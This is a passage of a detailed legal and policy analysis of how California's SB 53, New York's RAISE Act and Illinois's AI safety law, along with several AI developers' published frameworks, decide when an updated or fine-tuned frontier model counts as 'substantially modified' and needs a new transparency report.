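| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes, because it is a new frontier model |
| 9.99 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^23 | 1.001 × 10^26 | Yes, because it is a new frontier model |
| 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^23 | 2.002 × 10^26 | Only if the model is substantially modified |
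| 2 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | Only if the model is substantially modified, which is likely |

The third and fourth rows involve the same amount of later training but have different results because the counting rule measures the total computing power behind a model, not how much an update changes it. The rule therefore can't replace a definition of "substantially modified".

The rule also doesn't make clear whether some uses of computing power count. Reinforcement learning can take a lot of computing power to generate the answers that are scored. The act counts computing "for" reinforcement learning, which probably includes this step. It is less clear whether a developer must count the computing power that another model used to write synthetic training examples.

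### When another company does the later training

Suppose one company trains the model with 9 × 10^25 operations and releases its weights, and an unrelated company adds the other 2 × 10^25. The result still seems to be a frontier model, because the act counts the original training run without specifying who carried it out and adds the later training that "the developer applies".

But there may be no frontier developer, because the definition of that term requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The first company used 9 × 10^25 operations and the second used 2 × 10^25, so neither met the threshold on its own. On this reading, the second company can release a frontier model without publishing a transparency report.

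A court could avoid this result by counting the original run as part of the computing power that the second company "used", since the company built on it. This reading stretches the words, but the act provides that courts should construe it "liberally" to carry out its purposes. A court would have a stronger reason to adopt this reading if the two companies had the same owner. The act combines affiliates' revenue but has no such rule for their computing power, so a group could otherwise stay outside the law by dividing the training between two subsidiaries.

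If the original model was already a frontier model, the company that trained it is a frontier developer and remains responsible for the versions it deploys. It probably doesn't owe a report for a version that another company modifies and releases, because the duty falls on a frontier developer that is deploying a model. The company that modified the model owes a report only if it is also a frontier developer. It could be one because of a different model it trained, and the duty could still apply because the act refers to "an existing frontier model", not the developer's own existing model. A large AI company that fine-tuned a rival's open-weight frontier model could therefore owe a report when a small company making the same change would not.

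The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations asked the legislature to exclude models "substantially modified by unaffiliated parties" from the original developer's obligations. They argued in a letter, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that accountability would otherwise be "muddled". The final act has no such exclusion.

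That leaves some doubt about duties that don't depend on deployment. For example, a frontier developer must report critical safety incidents involving "its frontier models", but it is unclear whether those still include a copy that another company has heavily retrained.

### The numerical rule in SB 1047

California had already considered a more exact rule for modified models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have regulated "covered models", defined as models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would also have counted as one if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

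This rule also determined who was responsible. A company that exceeded both limits became a developer of the new model. Below those limits, the bill generally treated the modified copy as a "covered model derivative", and the original developer had to take reasonable care to keep it from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm, such as mass casualties, even if someone else had modified it.

| Change to a covered model | Legal status of the result |
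|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with 4 × 10^25 operations, costing $15 million | New covered model; the fine-tuner is a developer |
| Fine-tuning with 2 × 10^25 operations, costing $12 million | Covered model derivative |
| Fine-tuning that costs $50,000 | Neither, on a literal reading |
| Giving the model access to tools, without fine-tuning | Covered model derivative |

The rule in the third row looks like a drafting mistake. The bill's definition of a derivative included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would have excluded nearly all ordinary fine-tuning. In an earlier draft described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the test for a new covered model used only the number of operations. The legislature later added the cost limit to that test, and the same words probably ended up in the definition of a derivative.

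Under SB 1047, the model in the earlier example would not have been a covered model after its initial training with 9 × 10^25 operations, and the bill's fine-tuning rule applied only to covered models. The bill had no provision for adding the two stages of training together, so the company could have argued that the later training changed nothing. SB 53's counting rule does add them together. But SB 53 has no equivalent of the first row in the table, so a company that spends $15 million fine-tuning another company's frontier model doesn't become a frontier developer unless it meets the 10^26 threshold itself.

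The 2024 bill also defined a "post-training modification" as any means of modifying a model's capabilities, including removing safeguards and giving the model "access to tools or data". An early draft also counted dangerous capabilities that would appear only after fine-tuning or other modifications, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. SB 53 has no similar definition to settle whether connecting a model to new tools counts as a substantial modification.

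### How SB 53 changed during 2025

When the Senate passed SB 53 in May 2025, the bill covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Amendments on 8 July added the disclosure duties and an early form of the clause on modifications. The bill changed several more times before the Assembly passed it on 12 September, a date recorded in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*.

The marked-up July text in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) shows how much broader that clause was:

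| Version | Who had to describe a test for modifications | What the test was for | Required detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July 2025 | Any developer above 10^26 operations | New risk assessments and transparency reports | "In specific detail" |
| July committee amendments | The same, with revenue above $100 million | New risk assessments and transparency reports | "In specific detail" |
| Final act | Developers above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | Transparency reports | How the developer "approaches" the matter |

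The first version of the bill required every developer it covered to describe its test for a substantial modification. In September, the legislature divided developers into two groups and required frameworks only from the larger developers. This left smaller frontier developers with a duty to report but no definition of the term.

The July text required developers to describe when a modified model needed further testing, and dropping that requirement may matter more. The final clause concerns only disclosure, and the transparency report summarises whatever assessments the framework calls for. If a framework doesn't require new tests after a given kind of update, the report on that update may have little to summarise.

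The July committee amendments also treated a model's first crossing of one of the developer's own danger thresholds as a critical safety incident, which the developer would have had to report to the attorney general within 15 days. An update that took a model past a threshold for the first time would therefore have required a report even if the developer didn't consider the model substantially modified. The final definition of a critical safety incident leaves out threshold crossings.

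The legislature also narrowed the counting rule. The July text would have included modifications to an earlier model without specifying who made them. The final act counts only those that "the developer applies". This protects a company that releases a model's weights, because fine-tuning by others doesn't count toward the company's 10^26 threshold. The trade groups had asked in July for a guarantee that an original developer would not be treated as the developer of a modified model, and the new wording partly meets that request.

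### Who can update the definitions

Earlier drafts of SB 53 let the attorney general update the law by regulation. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes this as rulemaking authority over the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but the July text covered only the term "large developer". It would not have let the attorney general define "substantially modified". However, the definition of a large developer included the rule for counting later training, so the attorney general could probably have changed how modifications counted toward the threshold.

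The trade groups objected to giving the attorney general "unfettered" power over who was subject to the law, and the legislature removed the power in September. The California Department of Technology must instead review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year and recommend any changes to the legislature. The department can suggest a different way of counting later training, because that rule is now part of the definition of a frontier model. It has no specific duty to review "substantially modified".

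The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited public comments on the three definitions by 1 June 2026. Commenters could have raised the missing definition in the form's space for optional input. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Any definition the department recommends will have no effect unless the legislature amends the act.

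No other agency can define "substantially modified" by regulation under the act. The Office of Emergency Services can make rules only to let developers follow equivalent federal standards for reporting incidents. The term's meaning will therefore depend on developers' practice, which cases the attorney general brings, and eventually the courts.

### Whether California should have defined the term

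One argument for leaving the term undefined is that a computing threshold, such as SB 1047's 3 × 10^25 operations, is easy to apply but is a poor measure of risk. A developer can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny amount of fine-tuning, while a huge training run might mostly improve its translations. The governor's expert working group, whose report shaped SB 53, concluded that computing thresholds "may function best when used as an initial filter". That supports using 10^26 operations to decide which models to regulate, but not using a second threshold to decide which updates count as substantial modifications.

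Developers also know more than legislators about how their models change, and their testing methods improve every year. A company can revise its framework in a few weeks, but the legislature might take years to replace an outdated definition. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, defended this general approach in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). She said companies "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to publish and follow them. Publication lets outsiders compare the companies' tests and criticise the weak ones.

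The main objection is that each company decides when it must publish a report that may be inconvenient or embarrassing, which gives it an incentive to choose a high or vague threshold. Two companies could make nearly identical updates and both follow their own frameworks, yet only one might publish a report. Outsiders would find it hard to challenge the company that didn't publish, because they can't see its internal test results and the act doesn't require it to explain why an update fell below its threshold.

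California could have avoided some of these problems without setting a numerical threshold. The legislature could have defined a substantial modification as any change that made the latest transparency report materially inaccurate, and let large developers adopt stricter tests in their frameworks. Every developer would then have had a minimum standard, with room for better methods. The definition would have worked well for large developers, whose reports cover catastrophic risk. For smaller developers, it would have included a change that added a new language but not one that let the model help build a weapon, unless the legislature had also required their reports to cover risk.

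## Where frontier developers have drawn the line themselves

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modified model needs a new transparency report. Google and Meta have published tests that an engineer could apply to an update. OpenAI and xAI list events that may lead them to re-examine a model, but neither gives a criterion for a substantial modification.

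### Google's two conditions

Google comes closest to the statute's wording. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of which dates from 17 April, a later version of a model is a "substantial modification" if it meets two conditions:

1. It has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance".
2. Google believes that the increase could materially undermine its justification for treating the model's risks as acceptable.

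Google's example is a version that reaches a "critical capability level" the previous version had not reached. This is a level of ability, in biology or hacking for instance, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

Google checks for such changes when it finishes a round of post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow a model's initial training. It considers the new version's origin, size, types of input and output, and scores on general tests. It may also run lighter versions of its tests for dangerous abilities.

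Google compares a new version of a model with the last one that went through a full assessment, rather than with the previous release, so a series of small gains can add up to a substantial modification. Colorado's 2026 act, by contrast, has no rule for assessing several updates together.

The second condition excludes many large changes. Teaching a model twelve more languages gives it new capabilities but probably doesn't affect Google's case that the model is safe enough to release. Fine-tuning that makes a model stop refusing dangerous requests is a more worrying omission. It makes the model more dangerous, but it seems to fail the first condition because the model gains no ability and performs no better. Google assesses safeguards separately for models that have reached one of its danger levels. But its test for modifications doesn't clearly cover either change, though both should probably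 count under SB 53.

It is also unclear whether Google uses this test to decide when to publish a transparency report under SB 53. Under the framework, a substantial modification leads to another full assessment of dangerous capabilities. It would be natural to use the same line for publishing a report, since a new assessment would give Google new results to summarise, but the passage doesn't mention SB 53 or the disclosure it requires.

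### Meta's list of circumstances

Meta's test does concern publication. In April 2026 the company replaced its earlier framework with a longer one, which it announced in Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company will publish a "preparedness report" for each "closed or open" release of a frontier model. It lists four circumstances that this includes "as appropriate":

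1. Meta releases a new model that it has trained from scratch.
2. Meta significantly updates a released model, and either the computing power has increased substantially over the cumulative total for the last version with a published report, or the model has crossed one of Meta's risk thresholds.
3. Meta makes significant changes to a released model that materially increase its capabilities in the areas the framework covers: chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control.
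4. Meta considers a report appropriate for some other reason, including new legal requirements.

The opening words seem to commit Meta to a report for every release, which would make the list almost unnecessary. On a narrower reading, Meta has to produce a report only when an update resembles something on the list. The word "including" supports the broader reading, but Meta could cite "as appropriate" to argue for the narrower one.

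Like Google, Meta measures increases in compute from the last documented version. If that version took 2 × 10^26 operations and Meta then adds three rounds of reinforcement learning at 10^25 each, the increase is 3 × 10^25, or 15%. Meta gives no figure for a "substantial" increase, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 15% qualifies.

The third circumstance expressly includes new tools, such as programs that run code, and new types of input or output. SB 53 does not clearly go this far. Meta also promises to update a report when circumstances materially alter its earlier risk assessment. It gives two examples, a major incident and a switch from closed access to an open release, neither of which requires a change to the model.

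However, Meta promises less on timing than SB 53 requires. It commits to publishing the report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", while the act requires publication before or at the time of deployment. A report published a week after launch might satisfy Meta's framework but still be late under the act.

Meta's "controlled deployments", in which a limited percentage of a product's users get a model before its broad release, raise a similar problem. If a trial version is reasonably likely to be more capable in the areas of catastrophic risk, Meta will assess it first but publish the findings only with the later release. SB 53 would require a report at the start of the trial unless the trial counted as an evaluation, which is harder to argue the longer it lasts and the more people it includes.

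### Trigger points at OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under SB 53. OpenAI published it on 28 May 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' policies. OpenAI treats its "Safety and Security Model Report" as the transparency report that California requires, but doesn't explain when a model counts as substantially modified.

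The nearest rule is that OpenAI will update an existing report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks "has been materially undermined". One of its examples is a material change in capabilities through further post-training. This would be a workable test, and because it covers risk as well as capability, it could apply to an update that weakened a model's safeguards. But OpenAI applies it only to models that are subject to the EU's AI Act, so a model it offered only in the United States would have no stated test.

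OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. That exception makes sense for a periodic review, but SB 53 has no equivalent, so a substantially modified model needs a report even if its replacement is due in two weeks.

OpenAI could cite another passage, on "light touch" evaluations, as its method for all models. These are small tests that it may run when it releases an updated model, partly to find out whether the report needs an update. The argument is fairly weak, because OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run them and doesn't specify what result would lead to a new report.

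xAI's position changed during 2026, but the company still has no criterion. In the framework that xAI (2025) adopted on 30 December, it stated that it complied with the California act, yet it did not explain how it would identify a substantially modified model. The version that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June no longer mentions the California act. It adds four events that may lead to a "smaller-scale" evaluation:

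- the release of an updated model
- a serious incident
- a use or integration that materially increases risk
- a reason to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has materially changed

Much of xAI's wording closely matches OpenAI's, including the idea that an evaluation may show whether a report needs an update. xAI commits to a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year, so a long series of small changes should eventually get a proper review. It promises to document the results, but that doesn't necessarily mean publishing them.

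Both companies seem to have written these passages mainly with European rules in mind. xAI's framework cites the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and OpenAI's also serves as a public summary of the framework it maintains under that code. Covering EU and California duties together saves work, but the frameworks don't directly say how California's rules apply to modified models.

### Anthropic's separate compliance document

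Anthropic sets out its SB 53 commitments in a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Its announcement of the framework covers the risks Anthropic assesses, its tiers of model capability, its protection of model weights and its response to incidents. The announcement doesn't describe how Anthropic decides whether a model has been substantially modified.

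Anthropic has also proposed disclosure rules for federal law. In 2025 it suggested that developers update their system cards if models are "substantially modified", which repeats California's phrase without defining it. In June 2026 it instead called for a system card whenever a developer releases a covered model or adds "a major new capability" (Anthropic, 2026). The newer wording is clearer but probably narrower, since weakening a model's safeguards adds no capability. Neither proposal sets Anthropic's own duties under SB 53.

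| Developer | Published test for a modified model | What follows | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Capability or performance gain that Google believes could undermine its case for accepting the risk | Full assessment of dangerous capabilities | Version 3.1 in April, with more detail on risk management |
| Meta | Added computing power, a crossed risk threshold, a material capability gain (including from tools or new types of input and output), or Meta's judgement | Preparedness report | New framework in April |
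| OpenAI | No general test; for models under the EU's AI Act, whether the basis for accepting the risk is materially undermined | Updated model report | Current framework published in May |
| xAI | No test; four trigger points | Optional smaller evaluation | Trigger points added and California reference dropped in June |
| Anthropic | None in its announcement of the compliance framework | – | – |

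### What the companies published for point releases

A point release is an update with a new version number, such as 1.1 after 1.0. Outsiders often can't tell whether SB 53 applies to one, because they don't know how much computing power went into the model. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported estimates that only a few models exceeded the law's threshold of 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. It expected other major developers to cross the threshold soon. Some of the following reports may therefore have been voluntary.

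Meta's practice fits the broad reading of its own test. It released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July 2026 (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*). Meta published a separate evaluation report covering all three of the framework's risk areas, instead of adding a page to the original Muse Spark report.

Meta built Muse Spark Contemplating on Muse Spark, adding a system that coordinates several AI agents while they work on an answer. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* concluded that the risk thresholds were the same as for Muse Spark. Meta published a full report, although a developer could have argued against publishing one on the grounds that the underlying model was unchanged and no threshold had been crossed.

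xAI, now SpaceXAI, also issued a new document for a fairly modest update. Grok 4.6 had supplemental training on anonymised records from the coding tool Cursor. SpaceXAI gave it its own model card and, unless the card notes otherwise, tested the final version that customers use. This matters because a developer could otherwise repeat the previous version's results under a new name. But the card neither meets nor breaks xAI's own test, since neither of its frameworks contains one.

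According to ConductAtlas, Google published a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro that included results for Google's critical capability levels. Under SB 53, that card can serve as the transparency report. The card is weak evidence about the current test because Google probably assessed the model under the previous version of its framework. The card uses an "exploratory" risk category, which Google merged into another category in version 3.1.

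Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI likewise released a system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, in an article about a watchdog's allegation that the release broke California's law. The release came before the May framework, so we can't tell from it whether OpenAI was following its own rule.

### How much outsiders can check

These examples suggest that developers often publish a new report when they give a model a new version number. These are the easy cases, because a company that gives an update its own name wants people to notice it and normally publishes a report as part of the launch. The published tests matter more when a company retrains a model and keeps the old name. Outsiders may not know that such an update exists, let alone whether it crossed the company's threshold.

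Letting companies write their own tests has produced some good ideas that legislators could copy but probably would not have thought of first. Google and Meta both compare an update with the last assessed or reported version, and Meta recognised that new tools can make a system more dangerous. SB 1047's computing threshold for fine-tuning would have accounted for neither.

The tests are much less successful at limiting the companies' discretion. Anyone can see that Meta has added image input to a model, but only Meta knows how much computing power it has added since its last report. Outsiders can use public benchmarks to measure improvement between versions of Gemini, but they can't easily show what Google believed about the effect on its safety case. Colorado's 2026 act avoids this difficulty by applying the standard of what a developer "knows or reasonably should know".

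*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, makes a broader form of this criticism. It argues that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. For modified models, the wording of the commitments is also a problem, because when a company says only that it "may" run evaluations, even a whistleblower with complete records would struggle to identify a broken commitment.

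Companies could fix part of this without revealing trade secrets. Each could publish the date of every update to a deployed model, name the last version it fully assessed, and state in a sentence why the update didn't need a new report. Outsiders would still have to trust the internal test results, but they would know which decisions to question.

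## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's 2026 AI safety law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the phrase "substantially modified" from California's SB 53, and neither law defines it. But a New York state office can make rules under the act, so it could define the phrase. New York adopted this wording in March 2026. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed three months earlier treated modified models quite differently.

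### From the 2025 text to the 2026 text

The New York legislature passed the original act on 12 June 2025, according to the bill-tracking site BillTrack50. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the act or replace its whole text with that of California's law, then reached a compromise with its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores. New York governors can sign a bill on condition that the legislature later passes agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. Hochul signed the original on 19 December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026.

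In a memorandum that Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, Hochul objected that the original version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended act is more specific on many points, but not on what makes a modification substantial.

The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, ninety days after Hochul signed it. It may technically have been in force for about a week before the amendments postponed it.

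### How the original act treated changed models

The original RAISE Act did not require transparency reports, as Cooley points out, so a change to a model could not have required a new one. Large developers had to publish a "safety and security protocol" describing their safeguards against critical harm, their cybersecurity measures and their testing procedures. "Critical harm" meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of model conduct. Developers also had to review the protocol every year to account for any changes to their frontier models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*.

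Suppose a developer reviewed its protocol each January, and in February it made a deployed model far better at hacking. The annual review would not have required it to revisit the protocol until the following January. Under the amended act, the developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys the improved version if the modification is substantial.

The annual review was slower, but it had no threshold, so a developer that made ten small updates in a year had to account for all of them at the next review, even if none was substantial on its own. The amended act still requires large developers to review their frameworks every year, but a framework describes general methods, and the review no longer has to account for changes to the developer's models. A series of small updates may therefore never lead to a new document.

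The original RAISE Act also prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This prohibition didn't need a threshold for substantial modification because it applied to whichever version the developer was about to release. The amended act drops this prohibition.

The original act also covered some models derived from other models. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The original act treated a distilled model as a frontier model if the distillation cost at least $5 million. Suppose a developer spends $8 million distilling a frontier model into a small model that takes only 10^25 operations to train. The original act would have covered the small model, but under the amended act it is well below the computing threshold. The developer could also argue that it isn't a modified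 version of the larger model, because it is a separate model with its own weights.

The two versions also differ on unauthorised changes. According to the National Law Review, the original's reportable safety incidents included a critical failure of controls "limiting ability to modify a frontier model". If an intruder disabled a model's safeguards, the incident could therefore have been reportable before anyone was hurt. Under the amended act, unauthorised modification of a model's weights is a critical safety incident in itself only if it results in death or bodily injury.

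| Issue | Original act (2025) | Amended act (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer changes a deployed model | Annual review of the protocol must account for the change | Transparency report if the modification is substantial |
| New version would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Deployment prohibited | No prohibition |
| Developer distils a frontier model into a smaller one | Covered if the distillation cost at least $5 million | Covered only if the smaller model itself passes 10^26 operations |
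| Outsider gets past controls on modifying a model | Reportable if the failure of controls is critical | Reportable if death or injury results, or if another kind of critical safety incident occurs |

Accounts differ on whether the original RAISE Act required anyone to check the annual reviews. Cooley and Davis Wright Tremaine describe a yearly independent audit that the 2026 amendments removed, while MultiState reports that legislators removed audits and whistleblower protections before passing the act. MultiState is probably right, because Cooley also describes a section on employee protection that is missing from what appears to be the original act's section list on Public.Law, a private legal reference site. Cooley may have been describing an earlier draft.

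### Where the amended act follows California

New York's Senate Bill 8828, which amends the RAISE Act, repeats California's modification trigger in section 1421(3), including the words "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The duty to produce transparency reports therefore covers substantially modified models as well as new ones, though MultiState's summary mentions only new models.

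Section 1421(1)(f) likewise repeats California's framework clause. None of the sixteen definitions in section 1420 defines a substantial modification. Twelve cover the same terms as California's, and the other four cover "person" and New York's financial services department, its superintendent and the new office.

New York and California require nearly identical frameworks and transparency reports, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. California's legislature considered the words "in specific detail" in July 2025 but dropped them.

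New York's extra words could matter for a company that has no clear test for modified models. OpenAI could tell California that optional "light touch" evaluations are its approach to deciding when a report needs an update. Calling this a detailed description would be harder, because OpenAI doesn't specify which results would lead to a new report. A company that uses one framework for both states should therefore write it to New York's standard.

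New York's definition of "person" may also close a gap in California's rule for counting computing power, because it includes a "group of persons acting in concert". If two sister companies divide the training under a joint plan so that neither reaches 10^26 operations alone, the group is probably still a frontier developer. The definition doesn't close the gap when an unrelated company downloads a model's weights and trains it further, because that company isn't acting in concert with the original developer.

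The two states' laws differ less on modified models that stay inside the company. Both require large developers to submit summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, every three months by default, but in New York a developer needs the office's agreement to use a different schedule.

### Which versions New York covers

The RAISE Act covers a frontier model only if it is developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. California's act has no express territorial limit and may apply outside the state, according to Morrison Foerster. Cooley notes, however, that California courts generally presume that state laws don't apply outside the state. MultiState suggests that New York's limit could help the RAISE Act survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that restricts state laws burdening interstate trade.

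The limit refers to models, so it is unclear how it applies to versions. Suppose a Texas company offers a frontier model in New York, then fine-tunes a version in Texas that it deploys only in Japan. The act doesn't cover the Japanese version if each version is a separate model, but does if all the versions are one model, because that model also operates in New York. The trigger's reference to a "version of an existing frontier model" slightly favours treating them as one model, but that reading would require reports under the New York act for products that nobody in the state can use.

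A developer that does any of its fine-tuning in New York has developed the modified model partly in the state, so the RAISE Act covers that model wherever the customers are.

The RAISE Act exempts accredited New York colleges and universities when they engage in academic research on AI models, and also exempts Empire AI, a public-private research partnership. An exempt institution that would otherwise count as a frontier developer could substantially modify a frontier model and release it without a transparency report. California has no equivalent exemption.

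### The disclosure statement

Section 1428 prohibits large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with the state. SB 53 has no such requirement. The statement identifies the company, its offices, certain owners and three contacts.

A developer must renew its statement every two years, or earlier if the reported information changes materially or the frontier model changes owners, even if the new owner never modifies it. Modifying a model doesn't by itself require a renewal, because the statement's listed contents don't include the model's version or capabilities.

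The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so the office might make it more useful for tracking modifications by asking for a list of deployed models and versions. Each important new version could then be a material change that required a renewal, whether or not the developer considered the model substantially modified. That would be an awkward way to regulate updates, since the statement is mainly a record of who the developers are.

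### Models that someone else has modified

According to Hochul's December memorandum, as Davis Wright Tremaine quotes it, a developer's incident report about a model "modified by an unaffiliated third party" could describe limitations on the developer's knowledge. Sections 1420 to 1429 of the amended act contain no such rule, so the memorandum's point is part of the act's background rather than its operative text.

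Section 1422(3) requires a developer to report critical safety incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". As in California, it is unclear whether these models include copies that someone else has modified. For example, a developer might not have to report a deadly cyberattack if the criminal used a copy of its released model from which a stranger had removed the safeguards. Hochul's memorandum doesn't settle this, because it refers to an incident report "if any".

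If the developer does owe a report, the missing provision probably makes little difference. The 72-hour deadline starts only when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. The report must include a date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. The developer can say in the description that it knows little about the modified copy and file an amended report if it learns more.

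The developer may also dispute whether the modification was "unauthorized", which matters for one kind of critical safety incident. If the licence let anyone modify the weights, a stranger who did so had permission. If the licence prohibited removing safeguards, the modification was arguably unauthorised, even though the developer gave the weights away. The developer might still have to report the incident on another ground, such as harm from a catastrophic risk.

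Section 1427(3) preserves a large frontier developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm. That argument may help in a liability dispute, but it doesn't excuse the developer from reporting. The act also doesn't release the original developer when another company changes the model, whereas Colorado's 2026 act does if the change alters the system's use.

### New York's power to define the term

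The act creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services. Section 1429 authorises the office to make rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office could use this power to define "substantially modified", because nobody can apply the transparency report duty consistently without knowing what the phrase means.

The structure of the act supports this reading. Section 1422(8) separately lets the office designate federal standards for incident reporting, which is the only comparable power that California's Office of Emergency Services has. The general power in section 1429 must therefore add something to the power in section 1422(8).

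The framework clause requires a large developer to describe how it determines when a model is substantially modified. A developer might object that this wording leaves the decision to the company, but the objection is fairly weak because a company can describe how it applies a definition that someone else wrote. Smaller frontier developers have no framework, yet the same phrase determines when they must provide a report, so they would probably benefit most from a rule defining it.

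The office couldn't define the term however it liked, because a rule that counted every update would effectively delete the word "substantially". It could more easily defend a definition based on new capabilities, weaker safeguards, or whether the last transparency report is still accurate.

The office may also be able to require information about smaller updates. Under Section 1429, it "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would support safety and transparency. Morrison Foerster interprets this as allowing the office to impose such requirements. The section only uses the word "consider", but a power to consider requirements would be fairly pointless without a power to adopt them. If the office has that power, it could ask large developers for a dated list of every update, with a short reason for each decision not to publish a new report.

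No proposed rule or guidance on the meaning of "substantially modified" had been found by early December 2026. The office, Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), was still being set up in the autumn. Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). DIGIT opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

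The timing may partly explain the lack of a proposal, because section 1429 takes effect with the rest of the act on 1 January 2027. Developers will probably have to start publishing New York reports without an official definition.

DIGIT can also ask the legislature to define the term. From 2028 it must produce an annual report that includes any recommended changes to the act. California's Department of Technology makes recommendations too, but its required review doesn't cover this term.

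### Whether a New York definition would govern California reports

A New York rule would have no legal force under SB 53. A California court could consider it, since the two states' laws use the same words, but a rule from another state in 2027 would be weak evidence of what California's legislature meant in 2025.

New York's definition could still determine when many reports are published. Suppose DIGIT defines a substantial modification to include any update that materially weakens a model's safeguards. A developer that deploys such an update nationwide would have to publish a report for New York even if it doesn't think California requires one, and Californians could read that report on a public website. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as a "de facto national compliance standard", because developers deploy the same models across the country.

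A developer can rely on New York's definition in California only when that definition is broader than California's. If DIGIT excluded safeguard changes, a developer that followed the New York rule could still violate SB 53 by not publishing a report. New York could therefore raise the standard that companies follow in California but couldn't lower it.

A New York definition could also become enforceable in California through a company's own framework. Both states require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a company included DIGIT's definition in a single national framework, then ignored it when releasing an update, California could treat that as a failure to follow the framework. A company could avoid this by stating that the definition applies only to its New York duties, but it would then have to explain why Californians should get fewer reports.

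A separate New York definition would also carry some political risk. President Trump's December 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and a White House official complained to Spangler about "a patchwork of conflicting state laws". So far California and New York can answer that their rules on modified models are almost the same. That would be harder to argue if New York adopted a much broader definition.

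### Illinois and its annual audits

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Senate Bill 315, appears to use the same trigger. BillTrack50's summary refers to transparency reports before the deployment of "new or substantially modified frontier models". The summary doesn't mention a definition of that phrase, and the act seems unlikely to contain one. DLA Piper (2026) considers the three states' laws very similar in scope and substance, except for Illinois's audits.

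Illinois's audits could change how developers classify updates. Developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). If compliance includes following the framework's test for modified models, an auditor could compare the developer's internal test results with its decision that an update was minor. Outsiders can't do this in California or New York. But the auditor would need a usable test and a record of the decision. An auditor could check whether a new version of Google's Gemini had reached a critical capability level, but could do much less with a framework that only promises optional evaluations. The framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028, and because audits are annual, even a clear mistake in an update released that February might not come to light for many months.

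## The same updates tested under each law

California, New York and Illinois use the same words for frontier models, so the laws contain five tests in all:

| | 2024 Colorado act | 2026 Colorado act: modification | 2026 Colorado act: material update | California AB 2013 | SB 53, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object changed | Any AI system | Any ADMT | A covered ADMT, including settings and documentation | A generative AI system or service | A frontier model |
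| What makes a change count | New risk of algorithmic discrimination | Material change of use | Likely material effect on outputs, performance or stated use | Material change in functionality or performance | Undefined |
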